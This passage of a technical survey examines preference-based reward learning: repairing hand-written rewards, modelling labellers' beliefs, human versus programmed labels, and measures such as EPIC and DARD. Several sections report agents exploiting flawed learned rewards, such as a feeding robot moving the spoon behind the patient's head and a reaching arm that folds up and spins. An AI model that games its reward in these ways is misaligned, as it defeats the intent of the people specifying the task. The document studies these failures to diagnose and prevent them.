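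In the tomato grid, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 labels, the rival method that learns its reward model from scratch rewarded every visit, so its agent stayed at one tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this as a case of means treated as ends. The reward model was trained on many pairs in which the episode with more tomato visits was better, and it failed to separate first visits from repeats. The labels followed true returns, so the labelling mechanism that Marklund and colleagues analyse can't be the cause.

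Residual reward modelling, another competing method, also learns a correction, but it uses the ordinary loss and no reference policy. Its agent passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The labels favoured episodes with more of these tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes and the agent never explored the top half of the grid.

### Correcting a reward or learning one from nothing

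A hand-written reward supplies information about parts of the board that the labels don't cover. If no compared episode visits the tomatoes on the far side of the grid, a reward model learned from scratch has little basis for valuing them, but the hand-written reward already rewards collecting them. The hand-written reward can also fix the constant offset, because the penalties favour a constant of zero in g, which leaves the designer's negative reward for each move unchanged.

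These benefits depend on the hand-written reward being informative. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random neural network, repair did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. They suggest learning the reward from scratch in such cases. When the reward was only partly wrong, with a penalty on three of the nine tomatoes, repair still reached near-optimal performance but needed more labels. The reference policy mattered less, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the default.

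A correction can also introduce errors, because it is generally not a change in potential and so isn't guaranteed to preserve a good policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the penalties from the loss, the correction raised the reward along the reference policy's route. The agent then copied that route, which covers only three tomatoes, and ignored the rest.

The penalties can also cause trouble, because they discourage changes to the hand-written reward whenever it ranks a pair correctly, even if some of its numbers are wrong. If the hand-written reward underrates the best option and the agent settles on another that beats the reference policy, every new label agrees with that reward and the repair stalls. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example, and their theorem allows it because it guarantees only a policy as good as the reference.

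Label errors also affect the correction. On the tomato grid, increasing the noise setting by 10% made no difference, but doubling it reduced performance. Doubling the setting means that a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time is instead labelled correctly 75% of the time. Systematic errors could be worse. If labellers judged short segments partly by where they ended, the correction could pick up state values and add the mixture of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues warn about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided most of this risk by comparing whole episodes, but this made it harder to tell which moves were responsible for a label.

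## Labellers with mistaken beliefs, and people in place of programs

A labeller who judges a short segment partly by where it ends has to guess what the agent will do next, and the guess can be wrong. The labelling programs in the delivery experiments didn't have to guess, because they compared either partial returns, which leave out everything after the segment, or regrets, which they calculated after solving the board.

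### Separating the goal from the guess

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies labellers whose beliefs may be wrong. In its example, a labeller wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two segments. The first takes the robot to the left edge of a grid with a penalty of 1, and the second takes it towards the treasure with a penalty of 2. Most people would choose the second. But a labeller who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose the first. Both labellers have the same goal and disagree only about the grid.

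Marklund and Van Roy model such a labeller with a score that they call the bootstrapped return:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V̂(last cell)

Here V̂ is the labeller's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The usual logistic formula converts the difference between two scores into a preference probability. The learner fits r and V̂ together as separate functions, then trains the agent on r alone.

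Regret labels also reflect the labeller's beliefs, but a regret learner interprets them using its own map of the grid. If that map doesn't wrap around and the labeller still prefers the left edge, the learner will infer a large reward there.

Pairs of segments that end in the same cell give the simplest example of how the learner can separate rewards from the labeller's beliefs. On the nine-cell board, the dry route from a2 to b3 has a partial return of −2 and the muddy route has −4. The labeller adds the same V̂(b3) to both scores, so it cancels even if it is wrong, and only the rewards affect the label. Pairs that end in different cells can then reveal V̂. The learner can also separate the two without shared endings, because a cell's reward counts whenever the agent passes through it, while its V̂ counts only when the segment stops there.

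The main theorem makes this precise for unlimited labels on segments of every length. Suppose the labeller prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Then if r and V̂ together reproduce all the labels, r ranks endless futures as the labeller does. The labeller's beliefs can change r only by adding a constant. The theorem doesn't cover a labeller who thinks the robot could get stuck for good in either of two places, because the shift might then differ from cell to cell.

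Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong rule. For a learner that has a correct model of how moves work, the table shows whether unlimited labels lead to a reward that matches the labeller's goal.

| Labels follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
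| Regret | only if the labeller's beliefs are correct | only if the labeller's beliefs are correct | only if the labeller's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped learner handles partial-return labels by setting V̂ to zero everywhere. The partial-return learner fails on bootstrapped labels because it includes state values in the reward, the same mistake that causes means to be treated as ends.

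A simple example shows how the regret learner fails on partial-return labels. Suppose staying in a good state gives a reward slightly below 0, leaving it for a bad state gives 0, and every move in the bad state gives −1. Labels on single moves rank leaving above staying. The regret learner therefore learns that leaving is the better decision, and its agent goes to the bad state.

### Two labellers on one grid

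Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid where the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in the top-right corner and 0 elsewhere. The task never ends. Both simulated labellers expect the robot to move one step closer to the goal 90% of the time and otherwise stay put. One knows that the edges are walls, and the other believes that the grid wraps around. From the bottom-left corner, the first expects the robot to need about 8.9 steps to reach the goal and the second about 2.2, so they value that corner very differently.

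The segments were random walks of length 3, and the labels were stochastic. The learner had one reward and one value for each cell, or 50 numbers in all. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed every pair of segments that ended in the same cell.

The learner recovered the shared reward from either labeller. It needed about 15,000 labels to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, with the learned rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Only one of the 25 cells has a reward, so guessing zero everywhere would give an error of only 0.2. However, a robot that can stay in any cell needs only the goal cell to have the highest learned reward, which may take far fewer labels. Marklund and Van Roy did not train an agent to test this.

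The rescaling also removes any constant offset, so the test gives no assurance about tasks in which the agent can end the episode early.

Learning became much slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first labeller's values by 2, 4 or 8, probably because most of the labels then depended on beliefs about the future. Making every segment end in the same cell sped up learning, especially when the values were large. An experimenter can therefore prevent a labeller's mistaken beliefs from affecting the labels without knowing what those beliefs are, at least where it is practical to choose pairs of segments that end in the same cell.

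### People on the delivery board

A program follows the labelling rule the experimenter gives it. To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the delivery task, with the rewards expressed as dollar amounts. Each person drove the van on practice boards and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments from one 10 by 10 board. The researchers discarded data from anyone who scored poorly on questions about the task or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left the 1,812 labels from 50 people already mentioned. Since everyone had learned the same true reward, the researchers could score the resulting policies as they had with simulated labels.

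They first gave each preference model the true reward, fitted only its scale, and measured how well it predicted held-out labels. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. This means that partial return gave the labels people chose a probability of roughly 54%, and regret gave them roughly 57%. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since a tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Even so, both models predicted the labels rather weakly, though regret did better than partial return.

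In a second analysis, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. People evidently consider what can happen after the segment ends, which regret and the bootstrapped return account for but partial return does not.

Weak predictions were enough to learn good policies. Knox and colleagues divided the labels into training sets of equal size and learned a reward from each. With about 180 or more labels per set, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies nearly always had the higher return. With about 18 to 90 labels per set, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

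However, the partial-return model succeeded with people only because Knox and colleagues already knew its weakness and chose pairs to correct it. The model did worse than random driving without comparisons that included early endings, so they collected a second round of labels solely to supply them.

### Changing the labeller to suit the model

If people don't follow the learner's formula, an experimenter can look for a better formula or try to change how people label. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three ways to change people's labelling, all tested on delivery boards with people who knew the true reward.

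The first intervention showed people each segment's partial return or regret, without telling them to use the number. It is only a proof of concept, because nobody can calculate those numbers when the true reward is unknown. The second trained people to work out one of the two quantities and use it to label segment pairs, with feedback on practice pairs. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" in the control group to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" in the others.

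One follow-up experiment trained people on the delivery task and then had them label a space game with different rewards. A second changed the question on a board with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. A lucky exit improves the van's prospects without making the decision any better, so the researchers treated the change in expected return as a separate target from regret.

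Each percentage below is the share of labels that agree with a noiseless version of the target rule. The last column shows how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies, compared with the control group.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | Influenced group | Near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | more often |
| Number displayed | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | more often |
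| Training | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | less often |
| Training | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | more often |
| Training, new game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | more often |
| Training, new game | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | more often |
| Question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | more often |
| Question | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | more often |
| Question, tunnels | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | more often |
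| Question, tunnels | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

(The paper's summary table marks the question aimed at regret as a slight improvement in agreement, but the appendix gives the small fall shown here.)

In the four experiments without tunnels, the control groups' labels agreed with regret more than with partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier finding with new people, though on similar boards and with some of the same researchers. It also helps explain why the interventions had more room to increase agreement with partial return. People who learned to label by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 among those who learned regret.

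Even with the right number on the screen, people departed from it in about a quarter of their labels.

Training in regret had no effect on labels for the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned regret found it harder to focus than people who had learned partial return. The control group also already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. On the board with tunnels, wording the question to draw attention to expected return made the labels fit the regret model significantly better, but did not significantly improve their fit to the intended model.

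#### When better labels gave worse rewards

Training people in partial return raised their agreement with that rule by 22 points, but the learned rewards got worse. The researchers attribute the poor performance to the constant offset. They generated most of the segments at random, so the data contained too few pairs in which one segment ended early. When they added 50 such pairs with simulated labels, the partial-return learner reached near-optimal policies more often with every group's data.

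The choice of pairs may also have affected the experiment that displayed the numbers. In its second round of data collection, every pair contained one segment that ended early. These pairs made up about 46% of the partial-return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. Some of the improvement in learned rewards may therefore come from the pairs rather than the labels. Within each of the main training and question experiments, all the groups labelled the same pairs, which makes the comparison cleaner.

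Those experiments were small, with nine or ten people in each group. Each person supplied about 50 labels, and the significance tests overstate the evidence by treating every label as a separate observation. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups but only one of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

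### A crowd and a program label the same behaviour

In most applications, labellers have a description of the task instead of a list of rewards. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from such people with labels from a program. The tasks required a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run, rather than navigate a grid. Fifty people judged each pair of segments, and the majority choice became the human label. The program always chose the segment with the higher return under a standard hand-written reward.

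Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. Its reward model received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, and the last round was at step 190,000. The table gives the agent's score under the hand-written reward, divided by the score of an agent trained directly on that reward. The crowd's result comes first in each pair.

| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round on identical pairs | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
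| Average up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

In the first round, the crowd and the program gave the same label to 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd's labels nevertheless led to better policies than the program's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, which the crowd often declared and the program never did. This is plausible, because early behaviour is mostly random and a noiseless program marks one segment as better however small the difference. A tie trains the learner to value the two segments about equally.

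Selecting pairs on which people agreed strongly did not reliably help. In a separate test after one round, the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for random pairs. Only running scored higher than with random pairs, at 1.08 compared with 1.01, and that difference was within the variation between runs.

After the last round, the program's labels led to better policies than the crowd's on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. One agent trained on the crowd's labels for walking lifts both feet off the ground, so it is running.

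But other results fit this explanation less well. Agreement among the labellers rose from poor at first to moderate by the last round. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, increased from about 0.1 to 0.45. In the last two rounds, agreement between the crowd and the program fell for walking but rose slightly for standing, the task with by far the largest gap in scores. People may have had a consistent idea of good standing that differed from the hand-written reward. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference in goals rather than a failure to learn, and this experiment can't separate the two.

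### What simulated success suggests about people

Simulated labels are most useful for finding problems in the learner's formula. A constant offset cancels out whether people or programs supply the labels, and the partial-return learner needed comparisons with early endings with either source.

Comparisons between methods carry over to people less reliably. On the random delivery boards, each learner received labels that matched its formula, so regret's advantage showed only that regret labels are more useful to a regret learner than partial-return labels are to a partial-return learner. Regret also did better with people because their choices happened to be closer to regret, which simulated results could not have established. A more useful simulation would test whether each learner still succeeds with labels from several rules, including those of a labeller with mistaken beliefs.

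The number of labels needed is even harder to predict, because people depart from every rule tested so far and the learner's success depends heavily on which pairs people see. If simulated labels work on a small board like the delivery task, it is reasonable to expect that people who know the reward and understand the task can teach an agent its main goal. That success is only weak evidence that their labels will also produce the last improvements in behaviour, where Metcalf and colleagues found the largest differences between the crowd and the program.

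## Accurate predictions of preferences, wrong behaviour

Experimenters usually check a reward model by its test accuracy. They fit the model to some of the labelled pairs, then count how often it scores the preferred segment higher in the rest. High accuracy shows that the model hasn't just memorised its training labels. But the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while an agent looks for whatever behaviour the model scores highest, even if it appears in neither set.

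### A goal that is always on the right

In this example, the board is one cell high and seven cells wide, with the goal in the fifth cell. The agent can move left, move right or stay put, and every episode lasts 20 moves. The true reward for a move is minus the distance between the cell it ends in and the goal. All the labelled segments come from the first five cells, so the agent is never to the right of the goal in them. The table shows two reward functions that fit the labels equally well.

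| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (goal) | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach the goal" | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| "Go right" | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The learned reward, "go right", and the true reward give every training and test segment the same partial return, so their test accuracy is identical. An agent that starts in the first cell and trains on the learned reward walks past the goal to the last cell and stays there. Its return is 25 under the learned reward and −37 under the true one. Stopping at the goal has a return of −6 under both.

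A reward model may also learn a mixture of the two, with a weight a on the column number and a weight b on closeness to the goal. In the first five cells, a step to the right raises both features by 1, so the labels constrain only a + b. Past the goal, a step to the right changes the reward by a − b. If the two weights start equal, fitting changes them by equal amounts, so every cell from the goal onwards ends up with the same reward. The agent then gets no more reward for stopping at the goal than for going past it, and a slight difference in the starting weights can decide whether it stops there.

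If test pairs from beyond the goal make up 1% of the test set and "go right" gets all of them wrong, it still scores 99%, although its agent spends 15 of its 20 moves in the last cell. Researchers call this error causal confusion, because the model relies on a feature that accompanies preferred behaviour but doesn't cause the preference.

### Label accuracy and distance to the goal in a maze

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) reports both label accuracy and behaviour for agents in a maze. Positions are continuous, but the agent has the four moves of a grid world, each 0.02 of the maze's width. The true reward rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls, with a small penalty for bumping into a wall.

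Each label compared a pair of random 20-move trajectories and came either from a program that used the true reward or from a person who watched videos of the pair. The paper also proposes a method for extending a few labels to many pairs. The method groups trajectories that stay close together at every step, uses the labels to rank the groups, and derives labels for 4,115 pairs from the ranking. The table gives the average distance to the goal over three agents, each trained for 15 minutes.

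| Source of the reward | Labels | Test accuracy | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | – | 0.646 |
| Program | 4,115 | 0.895 | 0.841 |
| Program, extended | 4,115 | 0.954 | 0.746 |
| Person | 100 | 0.798 | 0.969 |
| Person, extended | 4,115 from 100 | 0.847 | 0.689 |
| Person | 200 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| Person, extended | 4,115 from 200 | 0.893 | 0.499 |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same accuracy, but one model's agent ended up nearly twice as far from the goal as the other's. The agent for the most accurate model (0.954) also ended up further from the goal than the agent for a model with an accuracy of 0.847.

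Distance from the goal is an imperfect measure of progress, because an agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall. Ward and colleagues therefore also judged whether each agent moved "meaningfully through the maze". Even the agent trained on the true reward stayed far from the goal, so the maze was hard for the learning algorithm too. This was one small study with a single reward model per row, but it shows that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

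Heat maps that colour each position by its learned reward show that the model trained on the 100 human labels gave a high reward for moving down near the starting position and distributed rewards poorly over the rest of the maze. This may explain why its agent just moved down. With the extended labels, the rewards were spread more sensibly, and a second map, showing the best move at each position, also improved.

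### Accurate reward models for simulated robots

The most thorough study of this problem uses simulated robot control rather than grids. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated 324 trajectories of varying quality by making it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. A program compared the true returns of all 52,326 possible pairs. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

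In the table, the first number in each pair is for the agent trained on the learned reward, and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | True return | Return under the learned reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
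| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The fourth column shows that the learned reward scored the agent's poor behaviour higher than the expert's on all three tasks. This rules out a simple training failure, because if the agent had just failed to find good behaviour under the learned reward, the expert's behaviour should have scored higher. The high test accuracy also makes it unlikely that the reward model was too small or had overfitted its training labels.

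The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. With the full set of labels, the expert scored 816 under the learned reward, while the agent trained on that reward scored only 191, so the problem was in the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's reward is easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

The feeding robot failed in the same way as the "go right" agent. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of a smaller distance. The robot could then get more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data.

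#### What made the errors worse

More labels had mixed effects. For the reaching arm, increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. For feeding, the success rate rose from 6% to 60%. Larger reward networks did not reliably help either.

Irrelevant inputs most clearly harmed the performance of the reaching arm. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its true reward does depend on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

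Label noise hardly changed test accuracy but greatly reduced performance. When the program drew its labels from the logistic formula, fewer than 3% were wrong, and test accuracy was at least as high as with noiseless labels. In theory, the sizes of reward gaps can be inferred from this kind of noise, but in these experiments any benefit from that was smaller than the harm.

Hiding information had an even larger effect. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

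Scratching was also hard because the reward model never learned from the separate measurements that the robot has to move the contact point while keeping its force below a limit. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had happened greatly improved performance.

### Training a fresh agent

An agent's good behaviour can also hide a poor reward model. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent trains while the learner is still updating the reward model, and the next segments for labelling come from the agent's own behaviour. By the end, the agent may behave well because of what it learned from earlier versions of the reward model, even if a new agent could not learn the same behaviour from the final version alone.

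In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this by freezing the reward model and training a new, randomly initialised agent on it. In the HalfCheetah experiment, a program supplied 2,000 stochastic labels on 50-step segments. The researchers trained the original agent for different numbers of steps, up to 8 million, while keeping the number of labels fixed. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

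With more training, the first agent improved but the fresh agents did worse. The labelled segments in an example with 8 million steps mostly showed good running, while those in an example with 1 million covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and so was poor at guiding a fresh agent, which must first get from bad movement to good.

Another experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide. One half is the "inside", where the agent should stay, and the true rewards range from −1 to +10. The learner had 2,500 labels on segments of 30 moves. In the grid experiments, a program computed a near-optimal policy for the finished reward model, so poor training of the second agent could not explain a bad result.

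With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the agent trained alongside the model, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The original agent had spent most of its time inside, so few segments covered the outside half. The network sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell inside. The original agent could miss such a cell, but the computed policy headed for it.

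Averaging five networks fixed the problem on this board. In all 20 runs, the fresh agent did at least as well as the first one, whose performance hardly changed. To see why, suppose each network wrongly gives a reward of 15 to a different outside cell and 0 to the others. A single network then rates one outside cell above an inside cell worth 10, but the average reward for each of the five outside cells is only 3. Averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes.

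Retraining worked in some experiments. On a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, fresh agents did slightly better than the first agents, and training the first agents for longer did not make them noticeably worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that hand-written rewards, once repaired, could also train new agents reliably. On the insulin task, however, performance eventually deteriorated when training continued for longer than it had during the repair. A retraining test therefore needs to run for at least as long as any later training that will use the reward.

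### Errors among the agent's own options

Test accuracy would be more informative if it measured the choices that the agent faces. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) compared test accuracy with accuracy on those choices in simulated robots. At each step, the robot generates 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations. A reward model scores the variations, and the robot takes the first action of their weighted average. "Harder" search puts more weight on the variations with the highest scores.

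The imitated policy alone opens a drawer in 10 of 10 runs, with a true return of 898. The table shows the results when the robot searches for something better.

| Reward used to score plans | Test accuracy | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search | Drawer opened, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | – | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 labels from a program | 0.88 | 707 | 504 | 11 of 20 |
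| 300 labels from one person | 0.97 | 851 | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The most accurate model produced the worst behaviour. The person, one of the two researchers, could not choose a winner in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened the drawer, even with those pairs ordered by true return. The robot chooses among similar plans, so its reward model must rank close pairs correctly, and a high score on clear-cut pairs is weak evidence that it can.

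The model from 500 labels shows the mismatch directly. Its test accuracy was 0.88, but across the robot's own candidate plans its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how misleading the scores can be:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how far the search departs from weighting the plans equally. Picking the best of N plans gives s = √(N − 1), or about 16 for 256 plans. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best score is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A real gain is then certain only if σ is below about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores. This threshold assumes the worst case. On another task, opening a window, harder search helped with every number of labels tested.

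### Would wider coverage solve the problem?

If gaps in the data cause these errors, filling the gaps should remove them, and on a small board it often does. A few labels comparing the goal with the last cell would rule out "go right" on the seven-cell board. Segments with random starting cells, as in the delivery experiments, would soon supply those labels.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fill gaps in the training data. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. With 1,000 synthetic labels, the reward model's test accuracy was 0.98, but it fell to 0.54 when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, it fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so the model usually chose the wrong cube. A perfect correlation doesn't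 always mislead the model, though, since a similar swap in a pushing task made almost no difference when the model had measurements instead of images.

Joint training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy after the swap to only 0.60. Increasing the number of labels per task from 200 to 2,000 helped little. When each label came with the reason "the cube is larger", a method that used the reasons reached 0.82, and 0.91 with 2,000 labels. The program also supplied the reasons, so they were always correct, which people's reasons may not be.

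Weakening the correlation also helps. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) ran experiments in which the type of prompt predicted the labeller's objective. When the training data contained no cases that broke this pattern, accuracy on such cases was just below 55%, and it improved as more were included. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models for robots need explicit examples of failure. The models it tested ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% on tool use.

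An experimenter who doesn't know where the gaps are can let the agent find them, then label what it does there. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planning robot's own behaviour, and the true return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Tien and colleagues added ten trajectories from the latest agent in each of 50 rounds and updated both the reward model and the agent, but performance stayed poor despite low test error. They call this test preliminary. Penalising the agent for leaving the training data made matters worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

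The difference may partly be that a small grid has fewer places for the reward model to overrate. Each correction can send the agent to another overrated place, but a small grid soon runs out of them, while a robot with dozens of continuous measurements may not. Even on a grid, labels that cover every cell may not cover every combination of features. Ten binary features have 1,024 combinations, and a correlation can survive in any that the labels leave out.

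No amount of coverage helps if the reward model can't observe what the labels depend on. Suppose the goal on the seven-cell board moves from episode to episode, but the model's only input is the agent's column. The same two segments then get opposite labels depending on where the goal is, and the model can at best learn an average over the goal's positions.

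## Ways to measure the gap between learned and intended reward

A reward model can predict labels well and still lead an agent past its goal, so experimenters also need to compare the learned reward with the intended one. The main measures for doing this have different requirements.

| Measure | True reward | Best policy for the learned reward | Labels or demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy regret | yes | yes | no |
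| EPIC | yes | no | no |
| DARD and STARC | yes, plus a model or samples of the transitions | no | no |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | no | no | yes |
| PPAC | no | no | yes, plus episodes to sample |

Policy regret and normalised return, which is a rescaled version of it, measure what most experimenters care about, but only on the board they tested. A learned reward that leads to no regret on that board can still fail on another.

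### EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares two reward functions without computing a policy. It starts by removing any potential-based shaping, the kind of added term that never changes the best policy. Each reward is replaced by a canonical form:

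C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random move, and E is the average over all three. A shaping term lowers the reward of every move out of s by the potential of s. This lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the potential of s. The term with s′ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way.

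The next step normalises and takes a distance at once. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

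Adding a constant c to every transition doesn't affect it either, because the constant has already disappeared from the canonical form:

c + γc − c − γc = 0

This is correct if episodes never end, which is what Gleave and colleagues assume.

EPIC was tested on 3 by 3 grids with hand-written rewards. It gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that looked quite different, because one was a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Two other rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", had a distance of 0.27 although they led to the same best policy when moves were deterministic. If the agent could slip, the best policy for "Cliff" took a safer row with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cell with a penalty of 4. Policy regret on the deterministic grid would have missed that difference.

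#### Learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues also compared learned rewards in PointMaze, where an agent moves continuously around a wall to reach a goal. One reward model learned from simulated preferences between five-step trajectories. Another learned directly from the true reward's values, and a third came from adversarial imitation learning. The hand-written "Mirage" reward matched the true reward except near a decoy state, which it rewarded more than the goal.

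| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, random and expert moves mixed | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The preference-learned reward had a small distance from the intended reward, and agents trained on it did well, even after the wall moved. The imitation reward had a large distance, and agents trained on it did poorly, although the agent that learned alongside it had scored −5.4. Retraining revealed the same pattern in other experiments.

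EPIC's rating of the Mirage reward depended on which transitions were sampled. Random moves rarely reached the decoy, so with those transitions EPIC rated Mirage closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards. EPIC detected the mismatch when the mixed distribution was used.

#### What EPIC guarantees

EPIC also limits policy regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its regret is at most

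16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the moves that the two best policies make. The same kind of bound holds on boards with other transitions, provided the coverage is adequate there. It shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but the constants can make it useless at the distances that experiments find.

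### DARD: leave out impossible moves

EPIC pairs states at random, so it uses the rewards of some moves that can't happen, such as a jump across the board. The training data doesn't include these moves, so a reward model may give them any value. This matters little if the model stores one reward for each cell entered, but it can matter a great deal if the model is a neural network that takes both the old and new states as inputs.

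Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state that a random move from s could reach, and S″ is one that a random move from s′ could reach. Only the last term can still combine states that don't follow each other, and those states are usually close together.

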